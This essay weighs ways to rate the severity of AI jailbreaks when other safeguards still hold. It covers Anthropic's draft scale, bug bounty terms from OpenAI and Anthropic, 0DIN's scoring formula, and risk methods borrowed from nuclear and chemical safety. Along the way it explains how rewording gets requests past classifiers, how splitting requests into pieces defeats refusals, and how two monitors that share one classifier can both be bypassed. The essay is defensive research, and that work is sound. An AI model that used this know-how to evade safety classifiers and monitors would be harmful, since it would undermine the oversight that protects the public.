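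Refusal training can lower other scores too. In the researcher's case, it cuts the number of types that get through from four to two, which reduces breadth. If the attacker has to keep rewording a request before the model complies, ease of weaponization also falls. These are different effects, so counting all of them isn't necessarily double counting. But each point deducted on a logarithmic scale is a large reduction, so an assessor who treats one refusal as evidence on several axes could greatly overstate how much refusal training lowers severity.

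Safeguards that act after the model answers lower the severity rating much less. Suspending the researcher's account a day later doesn't take back the exploits, so it can't reduce the capability gain. It might count under ease of weaponization, because an attacker who keeps losing accounts has to do more work. But Anthropic describes that axis mainly in terms of skill and effort with the model, and opening new accounts doesn't fit that description very well.

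Weaknesses in other safeguards are easier to take into account than their strengths. If a classifier bypass is rated CJS-1 because refusal training still stops the worst requests, and someone later reports a way past refusal training, the assessor can consider the two findings together and raise the rating. The outcome is less clear if refusal training had kept the classifier bypass at CJS-0, because the scoring stopped before there was a total to raise. A developer using the draft would at least have to keep CJS-0 findings open so that someone would think to connect them with the later report.

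The rating also doesn't show how much credit it gives to other safeguards. A CJS-0 rating can mean that the jailbreak would be harmless on any model, or that only refusal training stops an attacker from getting a browser exploit. FIRST's separate labels for Base and Environmental scores solve a similar problem in CVSS. Anthropic could similarly publish one level for the stack as deployed and another with the remaining safeguards turned off.

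### Who measures the uplift?

To estimate uplift, an assessor has to measure both the jailbroken model and the best alternative. Judging even one model's cyber capabilities is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers can find it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds for advanced cyber risks.

Benchmarks can help if they test how much harm an attacker could do with a bug. Anthropic points out that earlier ones mostly tested whether a model could write a proof of concept, which shows that a bug is reachable but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. A newer benchmark, ExploitBench, breaks exploit development into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each of them. Suppose a jailbroken model achieves 12 of the 16 on one flaw and the best freely available model achieves 9.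 The difference of three is useful to know, but it could be trivial or enormous depending on which capabilities they are. If one of the three is the ability to run any code on the target, it may matter more than the other 11 combined.

Uplift also varies by attacker. Novices may gain a great deal from output that experts would find useless, and there are many more novices. Anthropic gives its highest capability scores to jailbreaks that help experts. Mitchell reports that a material reduction in the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task also counts, so the scores take novices into account, but one number has to cover both groups.

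The developer usually has the best access for these tests, but it also has an interest in the result. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI labs listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of those labs. A lab has more room to contest a claim about uplift than a claim about a simple breach, because an outside researcher can prove that a classifier failed by producing the conversation but can hardly prove that attackers had no other way to get the same help. When Anthropic later reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, readers had to trust its judgment of what counts as critical.

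Resilient Cyber makes a related objection, that a scale owned by the companies whose models are being rated will lack credibility, and suggests that a body such as OWASP should run it. So far the industry seems to be doing the work itself. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 2026) that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system covering capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's proposal could help prevent every lab from having its own scale, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. But the Forum represents the developers, so its involvement doesn't answer the objection about ownership.

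Resilient Cyber also recommends that ratings reflect where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The CJS scale is designed for cases where an attacker uses a model as a tool, and it has no axis for what a hijacked agent could do with the access its owner gave it. AIVSS is better suited to cases involving hijacked agents.

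### Other companies' weak safeguards

An uplift rating for one company's model depends partly on how well other companies protect theirs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. If either of those two can match a jailbroken Fable 5, a bypass of Fable 5 saves an attacker little more than a few hundred dollars. The uplift rating describes the added harm fairly, but it is an awkward way to rate Fable 5's safeguards because a competitor's weak safeguards make Anthropic's failures look less severe.

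The problem is worst when a new technique breaks every leading model. Each developer could count the others' jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools and rate its own finding CJS-0, even though attackers overall have gained a lot. 0DIN's method handles this case better because its score rises with the number of models affected. Assessors could avoid the mistake by comparing against the tools attackers had before anyone knew the technique. But Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment, and by then the technique may have been public for weeks.

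### Small gains can add up

Rating each bypass by its own uplift can also miss the combined effect of several bypasses. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). A bypass that raises the chance to 90% on a single step raises the overall success rate to 11.7%, a gain of about four percentage points, which an assessor might reasonably rate Low. With five such bypasses, one for each step, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. The combined gain is 51 points, far more than the roughly 20 points from adding up the five separate gains.

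Anthropic's draft partly addresses this. A single technique that works on several steps scores higher on breadth, and assessors can raise the level of linked findings. But raising it is optional, and the assessor has to know about all of the bypasses. If an attacker uses a different company's model for each step, each developer may know about only some of them. The first bypass will also probably be rated Low months before anyone reports the fifth, so somebody will have to go back and change the rating.

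Partial coverage probably makes this situation more common. When refusal training stops two of the four types that pass a classifier, a large gap becomes a smaller one, so a developer with many layers may end up with many small findings instead of a few big ones. If the developer puts off fixing everything rated Low, those gaps stay open for an attacker to combine.

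## Third position: count a bypass only if it beats the whole system

Many bug bounty programs would ignore most of these small findings. The developer writes a list of forbidden questions, and a researcher earns the main reward only by getting the system to answer all of them while its safeguards are running. This is an end-to-end test because the result depends on the system's output, not on which safeguard failed. People who take this position want severity ratings to work the same way.

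### What the biology programs pay for

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used a strict version of this test. OpenAI opened it to vetted researchers in April, for GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of its coding agent, Codex. To win, a researcher had to find one prompt that would make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". The clean chat requirement kept researchers from first weakening the model's refusals over a long conversation. OpenAI's public terms don't define "prompting moderation", but the natural reading is that a prompt fails if it triggers the company's monitoring, even if the model answers all five questions.

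In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private program and doubled the main reward. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and GPT-5.6 is now the only model in scope until OpenAI announces a change. Participants still have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak more loosely. For the bounty announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), a jailbreak had to work consistently "across many topics" and be usable for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse. The announcement doesn't mention moderation, though Anthropic gives detailed instructions only to the researchers it selects. In May 2025 it moved those researchers to an ongoing invite-only program, starting with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that yield information about biological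 threats.

Two earlier Anthropic tests used fixed lists. In a trial of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen traffic according to written principles, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten forbidden queries and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying. A later challenge had eight levels and 339 participants. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

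The table compares the rewards, including those in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025).

| Program | What wins the main reward | Main reward | Lesser results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, eight-level challenge | One jailbreak for all eight levels | $20,000 | $10,000 for passing all eight with different jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty, 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak | Up to $25,000 | Not stated |
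| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | One prompt for all ten questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt for all five questions | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

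In 2025, OpenAI offered a fixed payment for one kind of partial result, but its 2026 terms don't include one. Researchers now can't tell in advance whether they will be paid for an incomplete result.

In biology, developers count only universal jailbreaks because they expect an attacker to need repeated help. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic assumes dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a trick that works on only one question would not help with the next.

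The length of the list also matters a great deal, even though it doesn't change how dangerous the prompt is. Suppose a prompt works on 80% of questions of a certain kind, and success on one question doesn't affect success on another. It has about a one in three chance of working on every question in a list of five (0.8⁵), and about a one in nine chance with a list of ten (0.8¹⁰).

### Cyber jailbreaks and general bug bounties

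Anthropic's HackerOne channel for Fable 5 is much more open. Anthropic invites reports of "potential" cyber jailbreaks and doesn't publish a list of criteria that they have to meet. Anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement, Gleave reports, and researchers may tell other affected developers about the technique. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its ordinary security bounty does pay, but the policy it published in May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from that bounty and directs researchers to a separate email address.

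OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty, and instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. The public program, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers planted text that hijacks another user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans.

That last category is an exception to the end-to-end test because it rewards the failure of a single safeguard, account enforcement. A researcher who gets around a ban doesn't have to obtain anything harmful from the model afterwards. OpenAI has no comparable category for a researcher who beats only the classifier or only refusal training.

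One possible reason is that an engineer can usually fix a flaw in account enforcement directly. OpenAI left model safety problems out of its first bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program because fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

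Google tells people to use the reporting tools in its products instead. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried these tools and found that they could flag a particular response but could not describe the technique that produced it. This is a serious limitation for anyone who has found a reusable bypass.

The rewards also differ. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT. For conventional security flaws, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays as much as $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI considers the jailbreak less severe, since bounties also reflect how hard the work is and how much a finding would sell for elsewhere.

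Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, as it stood in late 2024, also rates the final result, but for a different kind of harm. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker only changes what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue", gives it no severity in the table, and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. A jailbreak that produces a browser exploit would seem to be a content-related issue, however many safeguards the attacker had to beat. The classification mainly covers damage to Microsoft's systems and their users, and the exploit may harm neither.

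### 0DIN pays for breadth across companies

The bounty program 0DIN doesn't tie its score to one company's stack. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* ranks techniques from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and BM is the share of tested models that it breaks. 0DIN caps the counts at six vendors and 15 models. RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works, or 0 if it can't be moved to a new subject. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, converted from a percentage to a number between 0 and 1.

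In 0DIN's example, a technique breaks the models of three out of five vendors and seven out of ten models overall. It works on two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The four terms, 0.15, 0.105, 0.20 and 0.24, add up to 0.695, for a score of 6.95.

Breadth across vendors and models counts for 40% of 0DIN's score. Suppose 15 models from six vendors are tested. A technique that works on only one model, but gets perfect answers from it on all five of 0DIN's standard subjects, scores 6.5. A technique that works on all 15 models but on only two subjects, with an average quality of 70%, scores 7.3. 0DIN would rank the second technique higher even if the first had broken the most capable model in the world. That ranking makes sense for a program meant to warn the whole industry, but it is little help in judging the danger to any one developer.

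The formula has no term for the target's other safeguards. Safeguards that block or weaken an answer can lower the score indirectly, because the technique then fails on some models or subjects, or gets poorer answers. An account review a day later doesn't affect the score. 0DIN also doesn't record how many safeguards a successful technique had to beat.

0DIN does filter out weak submissions. Most of its standard tests require a score of at least 70%, and the copyright test requires 80%. A technique must also work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which 0DIN considers too prone to breaking content rules. This model requirement is a crude version of the baseline missing from the formula, because it disqualifies techniques that work only on those three families.

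### Measuring the other safeguards by attacking them

The best argument for the end-to-end test is that nobody has to guess how well the other safeguards work. AIVSS lets an assessor lower a score without testing the other safeguards on the requests in the gap. In an end-to-end test, the researcher sends those requests to the whole system, and the attack succeeds only if refusal training also fails to stop some of the requests that the classifier misses.

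This standard applies only to the safeguards that the researcher faces. A developer that has invited someone to attack its model presumably won't ban that person for trying, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly it would ban a real attacker. A vetted participant also doesn't test the controls meant to keep strangers out. In most bounties, "the whole system" probably means the safeguards that act while the model is answering.

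The test also keeps out trivial reports, such as OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. If OpenAI paid for each of these, its staff would have less time for reports of working attacks. A fixed list helps because the developer has decided beforehand which answers would be dangerous, so the researcher and the developer have less to argue about afterwards.

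Without a list of questions, people may argue about what counts as success. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, partly by breaking sensitive requests into smaller pieces. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic responded that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help, not just get past a refusal. Deciding what help is "meaningful" requires a judgment about uplift, so the third position depends partly on the second unless someone already made that judgment when choosing the questions.

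### Near misses that leave no record

The main objection is that an end-to-end test doesn't record one safeguard's failure when another happens to hold. In the full redundancy case, the new wording gets four types of exploit request past the classifier, but refusal training stops all four. The researcher sees only refusals and may not realize that the classifier has failed. The researcher then has nothing to submit, so the developer may not find out either. If the developer later relaxes refusals, all four types could start getting through with wording that someone found months earlier.

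When other safeguards partly cover the gap, the outcome depends on which types the challenge includes. The researcher's wording gets working exploits for types 3 and 4, so it would win a challenge made up of those two but fail one that used all ten, even though it had beaten every safeguard on those two before the account was suspended. Someone who rated the gap as low severity because of the failed challenge would be overlooking both types.

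OpenAI's moderation condition could hide a larger failure. Suppose a prompt gets the model to answer all five biology questions but a monitor flags the conversation. Refusal training has failed completely, yet the submission doesn't qualify for the main reward. The public terms treat the submission the same way whether the monitor blocked the answers before the researcher could read them, in which case the system as a whole worked, or flagged them only after the information was out.

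An end-to-end test is also slow to show that a safeguard is getting worse, because other safeguards block many of the attacks it misses. Suppose a classifier and refusal training each let through 10% of attacks, independently of each other, so that 1% get past both. If an update weakens the classifier so that it lets through 50%, then 5% get past both. Testers who try 20 attacks on the whole system have an 82% chance of seeing no successes before the update and a 36% chance after it. If they tried the same 20 attacks on the classifier alone, they would expect about two to get through before the update and ten after it.

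Bounties can make this worse by giving researchers a reason to withhold partial attacks. Someone who has beaten only the classifier may do better to wait and look for a way past refusal training than to report half an attack for an unknown sum. Another researcher may already have the other half, but OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings, so the two may never learn that their techniques work together.

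### Can a bounty pay for half an attack?

Supporters of the end-to-end test can reply that a developer can also keep records of attempts that don't earn the main reward. It can see in its logs which safeguard stopped an attempt, even when the researcher can't. Anthropic's eight-level challenge produced more than 300,000 chat interactions, and sorting the failed attempts by the layer that stopped them would have been an easy way to look for weak classifiers. Anthropic also runs offline classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts, so it could keep similar records for ordinary traffic.

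Developers sometimes also pay for incomplete results. HackerOne reports that Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000 in the eight-level challenge. The two advertised prizes total $30,000, so the other $25,000 apparently went to results outside the strict terms. One of the four teams passed every level with a jailbreak that was only "borderline-universal".

But these payments were for techniques that worked on fewer questions, or for using several techniques instead of one. Every team still had to get harmful answers out of the system. A prompt that gets answers to three of OpenAI's five questions is a partial win, but one that gets all five past the classifier is not if the model then refuses to answer them. OpenAI could choose to reward the second prompt anyway, but the public terms give researchers no reason to expect that.

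A separate, smaller reward for beating one safeguard consistently would be a better answer. The researcher would have to show that the technique works on many requests the safeguard should stop, which would keep out most trivial reports. The developer would also have to tell researchers which layer blocked each attempt, as OpenAI already does for its contracted testers. This feedback would also help a dishonest participant build a complete attack, so it is probably suitable only for vetted researchers. The payment could be small, like the $100 that Anthropic's security bounty offers, at the company's discretion, for reports that only lead it to describe a risk in its documentation.

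Recording near misses still wouldn't establish how severe they are. If the developer logs a classifier failure without rating it, the failure has no repair deadline and may be fixed only after everything that has one. To rate it, someone has to decide how much a broken classifier matters while refusal training still holds, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure.

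## Fourth position: rate the rise in total risk, as reliability engineers do

Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants regularly decide how much one broken safeguard matters while others still work. They estimate how much the fault raised the chance of an accident, given everything else that could have prevented one. The manager who rated the researcher's finding by the rise in residual risk wants the same kind of estimate for an AI model.

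The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated its inspection findings at commercial reactors this way since 2000, giving each finding a color based on how much risk it added. The current rules are in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

### How a finding gets its color

Inspectors start from what the company running the plant did wrong. If a pump fails because nobody wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, they treat the lack of that procedure as the deficiency and the pump failure as its result. The distinction is useful because the same mistake may have damaged other pumps. Likewise, when one wording of a request gets past a classifier, an AI developer could look for the reason the classifier missed it, since other wordings may get through for the same reason.

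The inspector then screens the deficiency with a list of questions. Minor deficiencies get no color, and some findings can be rated Green, the lowest color, at this stage. For many of the rest, a risk analyst uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of the plant. The model starts with events such as fires, storms and power cuts, and follows the combinations of equipment failure and human error that would damage the reactor core. The analyst compares the plant in its normal state with the plant while the equipment was faulty. The model assumes the remaining safeguards work at their estimated reliability, so they lower the result wherever they would help.

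The difference is the rise in core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year. The NRC also has limits for large early releases of radiation, and these limits are ten times stricter.

| Color | Safety significance | Added core-damage accidents per million years | Added large early releases per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 | Up to 0.1 |
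| White | Low | More than 1, up to 10 | More than 0.1, up to 1 |
| Yellow | Moderate | More than 10, up to 100 | More than 1, up to 10 |
| Red | High | More than 100 | More than 10 |

A panel reviews any finding that may be worse than Green and chooses a preliminary color. The company can then challenge the analysis in writing or at a public conference and can appeal the final decision. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

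The company must still comply with its license and the NRC's other requirements when a finding gets a low color. AI developers could do the same: refusal training might lower the rating of a classifier gap, but the developer would still have to repair the classifier. This would partly address the worry that credit lets safeguards decay.

The NRC also rates findings separately from actual events. In an early version of the manual, the NRC (2000) described the risk of an actual event as the probability that the core could have been damaged at that moment, given the known conditions. A finding is rated on all the events that might have happened while the fault existed. For a jailbreak, this would mean assessing what a known attacker could have done with it and, separately, the risk from leaving the gap open.

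### A cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer

On November 2, 2022, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina were running a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator when they saw fuel leaking. They stopped the test after about six hours and found a crack extending 140 degrees around a pipe. The plant relies on two of these generators, A and B, to power safety equipment if it loses outside electricity.

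Similar parts had cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, including one on generator B. Dominion Energy, which runs the plant, had replaced them without substantially changing the design or maintenance. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) treats that failure to correct the underlying problem as the deficiency.

The analyst estimated that generator A could not have completed a 24-hour emergency run at any time in the previous 162 days. The plant still had generator B, an underground power line from a hydroelectric plant's switchyard, portable emergency equipment known as FLEX, and a steam-driven pump that could cool the reactor. With all of these counted, the fault added 29.2 core-damage accidents per million years, so the preliminary color was Yellow. If the fault had lasted only 16 days, the rise in risk would have been about a tenth as large and the color would have been White.

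Fires accounted for 96% of the increase. In the most important fire scenarios, the plant lost its normal power supply and could not use generator B, because the fire had damaged that generator's side of the electrical system or because the generator was unavailable for another reason. Generator B's reliability in routine tests would be a poor measure of its value in a fire that also cut its cables.

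The analyst also changed some assumptions to see how much they mattered:

| Assumption | Added core-damage accidents per million years |
| --- | --- |
| Best estimate | 29.2 |
| No credit for the hours generator A would run before failing | 42.2 |
| Workers twice as likely to fail to connect the underground line | 58.1 |
| No credit for FLEX | 31.7 |
| Selected values from Dominion's own risk model | 36.0 |

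FLEX lowered the estimate by only about 8% because, in the worst scenarios, the steam-driven pump failed early and the core would have overheated before workers could set up the portable equipment. By contrast, the total doubled when the analyst raised the chance of one human error from 4.4% to 8.8%. This analysis shows which remaining safeguards the color depends on, which a single mitigation factor like the one in AIVSS cannot do.

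All five estimates are well inside the Yellow range, but the NRC (2023) made the final color White that December. Dominion had supplied new information, including an analysis showing that generator A could run for six hours in an emergency. The six hours probably mattered because, as the NRC had noted in October, Dominion was studying whether the generator would remove enough heat before it failed to give workers time to set up FLEX. None of the reruns had tested this possibility, so their agreement made the Yellow rating look firmer than it was.

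### What counts as a protection layer?

Chemical engineers often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst chooses one accident, estimates how often something starts it, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. Suppose a fuel tank's level gauge fails once every ten years, and the tank keeps filling when it does. An operator who should respond to a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shutoff fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year).

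The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, so LOPA has strict rules about which layers an analyst may count. Instrumentation Tools' *Protection Layers* lists four requirements: a layer should be designed for the specific risk, independent, dependable and verifiable (many engineers say "auditable"). After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, British regulators and industry set similar requirements in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which calls a layer "effective" if it can prevent the accident by itself.

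An effective layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time. A high-level alarm is only part of a layer unless someone is required to respond to it and can stop the flow. The consultancy Primatech points out that a safeguard may qualify as a layer in one scenario but not in another. In the researcher's case, refusal training could earn credit against exploit types 1 and 2 but none against types 3 and 4. Account review might qualify against an attack that needs weeks of help, but not against the theft of one exploit.

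The independence requirement rules out more safeguards than people might expect. If the high-level alarm reads from the same gauge that failed, it won't sound. The analyst then has to remove the alarm from the calculation, which raises the expected overflow rate to once in 1,000 years.

The same reasoning applies when two protective devices share a sensor. Suppose the sensor fails 5% of the time, and the remaining parts of each device also fail 5% of the time, independently. Each device then fails in nearly 10% of emergencies, and both fail in about 5%, because neither can act when the sensor is broken. If the two devices failed independently of each other, both would fail in only about 1% of emergencies. Under the simplest version of LOPA, the analyst counts the two devices as one layer.

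AI safeguards can share a sensor too. If a new wording keeps the fast classifier in OpenAI's two-tier monitor from recognizing a conversation's topic, the slower reasoning model never receives the conversation and should get no credit against that wording. Human reviewers who look only at flagged conversations would also miss it.

People can also make layers dependent. Under the British guidance, an operator who forgot to stop filling the tank may not count as the person who will respond to the alarm. The guidance also warns that if operators come to rely on an aid, such as a timer that signals when filling should end, a claim about their own reliability may be unrealistic.

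Many real layers are somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a paper for an American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) conference, describes layers that are "almost" independent but share electricity, compressed air or cooling water. Two AI safeguards might similarly share a base model or training data. Developers have to measure whether that makes them miss the same requests.

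### How much credit a layer earns

Once a layer qualifies, the analyst still needs its probability of failure. AIChE's LOPA book uses one in 100 for a pressure relief valve and one in ten for a basic process control system. Published figures for relief valves range from one in ten to one in 100,000, depending on operating conditions and other factors. The book's relief valve figure is therefore a cautious convention for screening, and it assumes adequate design, inspection and maintenance.

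The British guidance is also cautious. An analyst can't claim that an alarm working through the basic control system cuts risk by more than a factor of ten. The same limit applies to automatic protection that doesn't meet the European standard BS EN 61511. Analysts who use manufacturers' performance data have to consider that the equipment may do much worse on a real site than in an ideal test. AI developers should be similarly careful with a refusal rate from a test set.

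Auditability means that someone keeps checking the layer after it has earned credit. These checks normally include functional tests for equipment and may include emergency exercises and training records for people. Occasional, unscheduled checks earn no credit, even if they sometimes catch a problem.

A later pump failure at V.C. Summer shows why these checks matter. The steam-driven pump, one of the backups in the analysis of generator A, shut itself down during a routine test in November 2025 because worn and misaligned parts were binding. Dominion Energy's *Response to Apparent Violation* (2026) argued for a Green finding. It argued that the pump would have worked in a real emergency, when pumping water into the steam generators slows the acceleration of the pump's turbine. The pump had successfully pumped water into them in October.

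The NRC made the finding White anyway in June 2026. *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (Marlin, 2026), a forum post quoting an American Nuclear Society report, traces the lack of preventive maintenance on the pump's governor valve linkage as far back as 2017. The NRC therefore gave credit in 2023 to a pump with a maintenance problem that nobody had yet identified, though this doesn't prove the pump would have failed in 2022.

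### The beta-factor model of common cause

Counting two connected devices as one layer is safe, but it can be too strict when they share only a few weaknesses. The beta-factor model gives partial credit. Beta (β) is the share of a layer's failures that come from a common cause that also defeats the other layer. If each layer fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is:

Joint failure = [(1 − β) × Q]² + β × Q

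The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and β × Q covers common causes. (The formula ignores the tiny overlap between the two.) Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Coincidences contribute 0.009², or 0.000081, and common causes contribute 0.001. The probability of joint failure is therefore about 0.00108, nearly 11 times the 0.0001 given by multiplying 1% by 1%.

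| β | Both layers fail | The other layer fails, given that one has failed | Risk reduction from the other layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 2% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 10.8% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.01000 | 100% | None |

The third column, the conditional miss rate, is the one that matters for a safeguard gap. Once the researcher has a wording that gets past the classifier, the classifier doesn't protect against that wording, however low its overall miss rate. If β is 0.1, a second layer that looks 99% reliable in separate tests would miss about 11% of what gets past the first.

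Credit can never exceed 1/β in this model, however reliable the layers are. With β at 0.1, the second layer can reduce risk by at most a factor of ten. Adding a third layer with the same common cause lowers joint failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. A developer in that position would reduce risk much more by removing the common cause than by adding another similar classifier.

The NRC's analysis of generator A included a similar adjustment. When the analyst marked the generator as failed, the software recalculated the chance of a common-cause failure. This was sensible because both generators had the same vulnerable type of fuel piping, and the part that cracked on generator B in 2014 was much like the parts that cracked on A.

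A single β is still a crude description of two AI safeguards. It can't describe layers that cover each other's weaknesses, as in the full redundancy case. There, none of the ten types get past both layers, but with two miss rates of 40%, even a β of zero, which assumes independence, predicts that 1.6 will. β is also an average over many failures, whereas an assessor usually has to rate one particular bypass.

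### Keeping severity apart from detection

Carmakers and other manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find problems in a design or production process. Engineers list the ways something can fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. A high detection rating means existing checks are unlikely to catch the problem.

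Engineers traditionally multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Multiplying them has the same weakness as other arithmetic on ordinal categories. For example, a brake failure that could kill someone, rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, would get the same score of 80 as an annoying rattle rated 2, 5 and 8.

In 2019, the American and German automotive industry groups AIAG and VDA largely replaced this number in their joint handbook with Action Priority, a table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. The table puts the most weight on severity, followed by occurrence and then detection. The brake failure gets a high priority, and the rattle gets a low one.

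If FMEA were applied to a jailbreak that produced a browser exploit, the severity rating would be the same whether or not monitoring was likely to catch the exploit. Better monitoring could improve the detection rating, and stronger refusal training could lower the occurrence rating. Readers would see all three ratings, so they could tell, as they can't from CJS-0, whether a low priority came from a harmless output or from confidence in the other safeguards.

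FMEA is weaker on combinations of failures, because engineers normally examine failures one at a time. A team might rate the classifier and refusal training separately and give each a good detection rating because the other is there to catch its mistakes. The ratings would then not show that the same wording defeats both.

### The objection: little failure data and an intelligent opponent

These methods work best for equipment with a long service history. The NRC could use industry records to estimate how often diesel generators and FLEX equipment fail, and it still changed the finding's color after one new analysis. AI developers have much less data. They release new models every few months, retrain classifiers in between, and rarely know how many people are trying to misuse a model or how often they succeed. A calculated rise in risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough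 to move a finding by a full color on the NRC's scale.

An intelligent opponent is the bigger problem. An attacker can look for the requests that both safeguards miss and use only those, whereas a crack in a fuel pipe is no more likely to appear on the day generator B is under repair. A 1% miss rate on a test set therefore doesn't mean an attacker has a 1% chance of success. The number of attempts may also jump overnight once someone publishes a bypass. Reliability data from the previous year would be almost useless for predicting either change.

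The NRC doesn't rate every finding by core damage frequency. It has separate procedures for physical security and cybersecurity, and it keeps the cybersecurity one secret. Under the NRC (2005) manual, the agency used other grounds to assign significance in areas of safety that it couldn't relate to core damage or containment failure. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) allows a qualitative assessment when the available risk tools can't easily estimate a finding's significance.

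The security results are hard for outsiders to judge. The NRC reported 64 security findings in 2025, none above Green. Perhaps the plants were well defended, or perhaps the scale is lenient toward security gaps. The details that would help settle this are understandably not public. AI developers who keep their jailbreak reports secret will face the same suspicion when they give mostly low ratings.

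The method can also be too slow. The White rating for generator A came almost 14 months after the leak. That delay is tolerable when the operator has already replaced the pipe, but a developer facing a public jailbreak may have to choose a response the same day.

### Rules for credit without the failure rates

Supporters of the fourth position can reply that the rules for granting credit don't depend on precise failure rates. An assessor doesn't need to know how many attackers there are to discover that a monitor never receives the conversations in a gap. BS EN 61511 also allows the required check for common-cause and other dependent failures to be "qualitative or quantitative". A developer could therefore require each remaining safeguard to pass a set of tests before letting it lower a rating.

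| Rule | What the assessor should establish |
| --- | --- |
| Specific | The safeguard stops the harmful requests in this gap, including the most dangerous ones |
| Effective in time | It detects the misuse and stops it before the attacker gets what the attack needs |
| Independent | It doesn't rely on the broken safeguard's output, and the cause of the bypass doesn't also defeat it |
| Dependable | It keeps working over repeated, realistic attempts, at the level the credit assumes |
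| Auditable | Someone retests it regularly and keeps the results |

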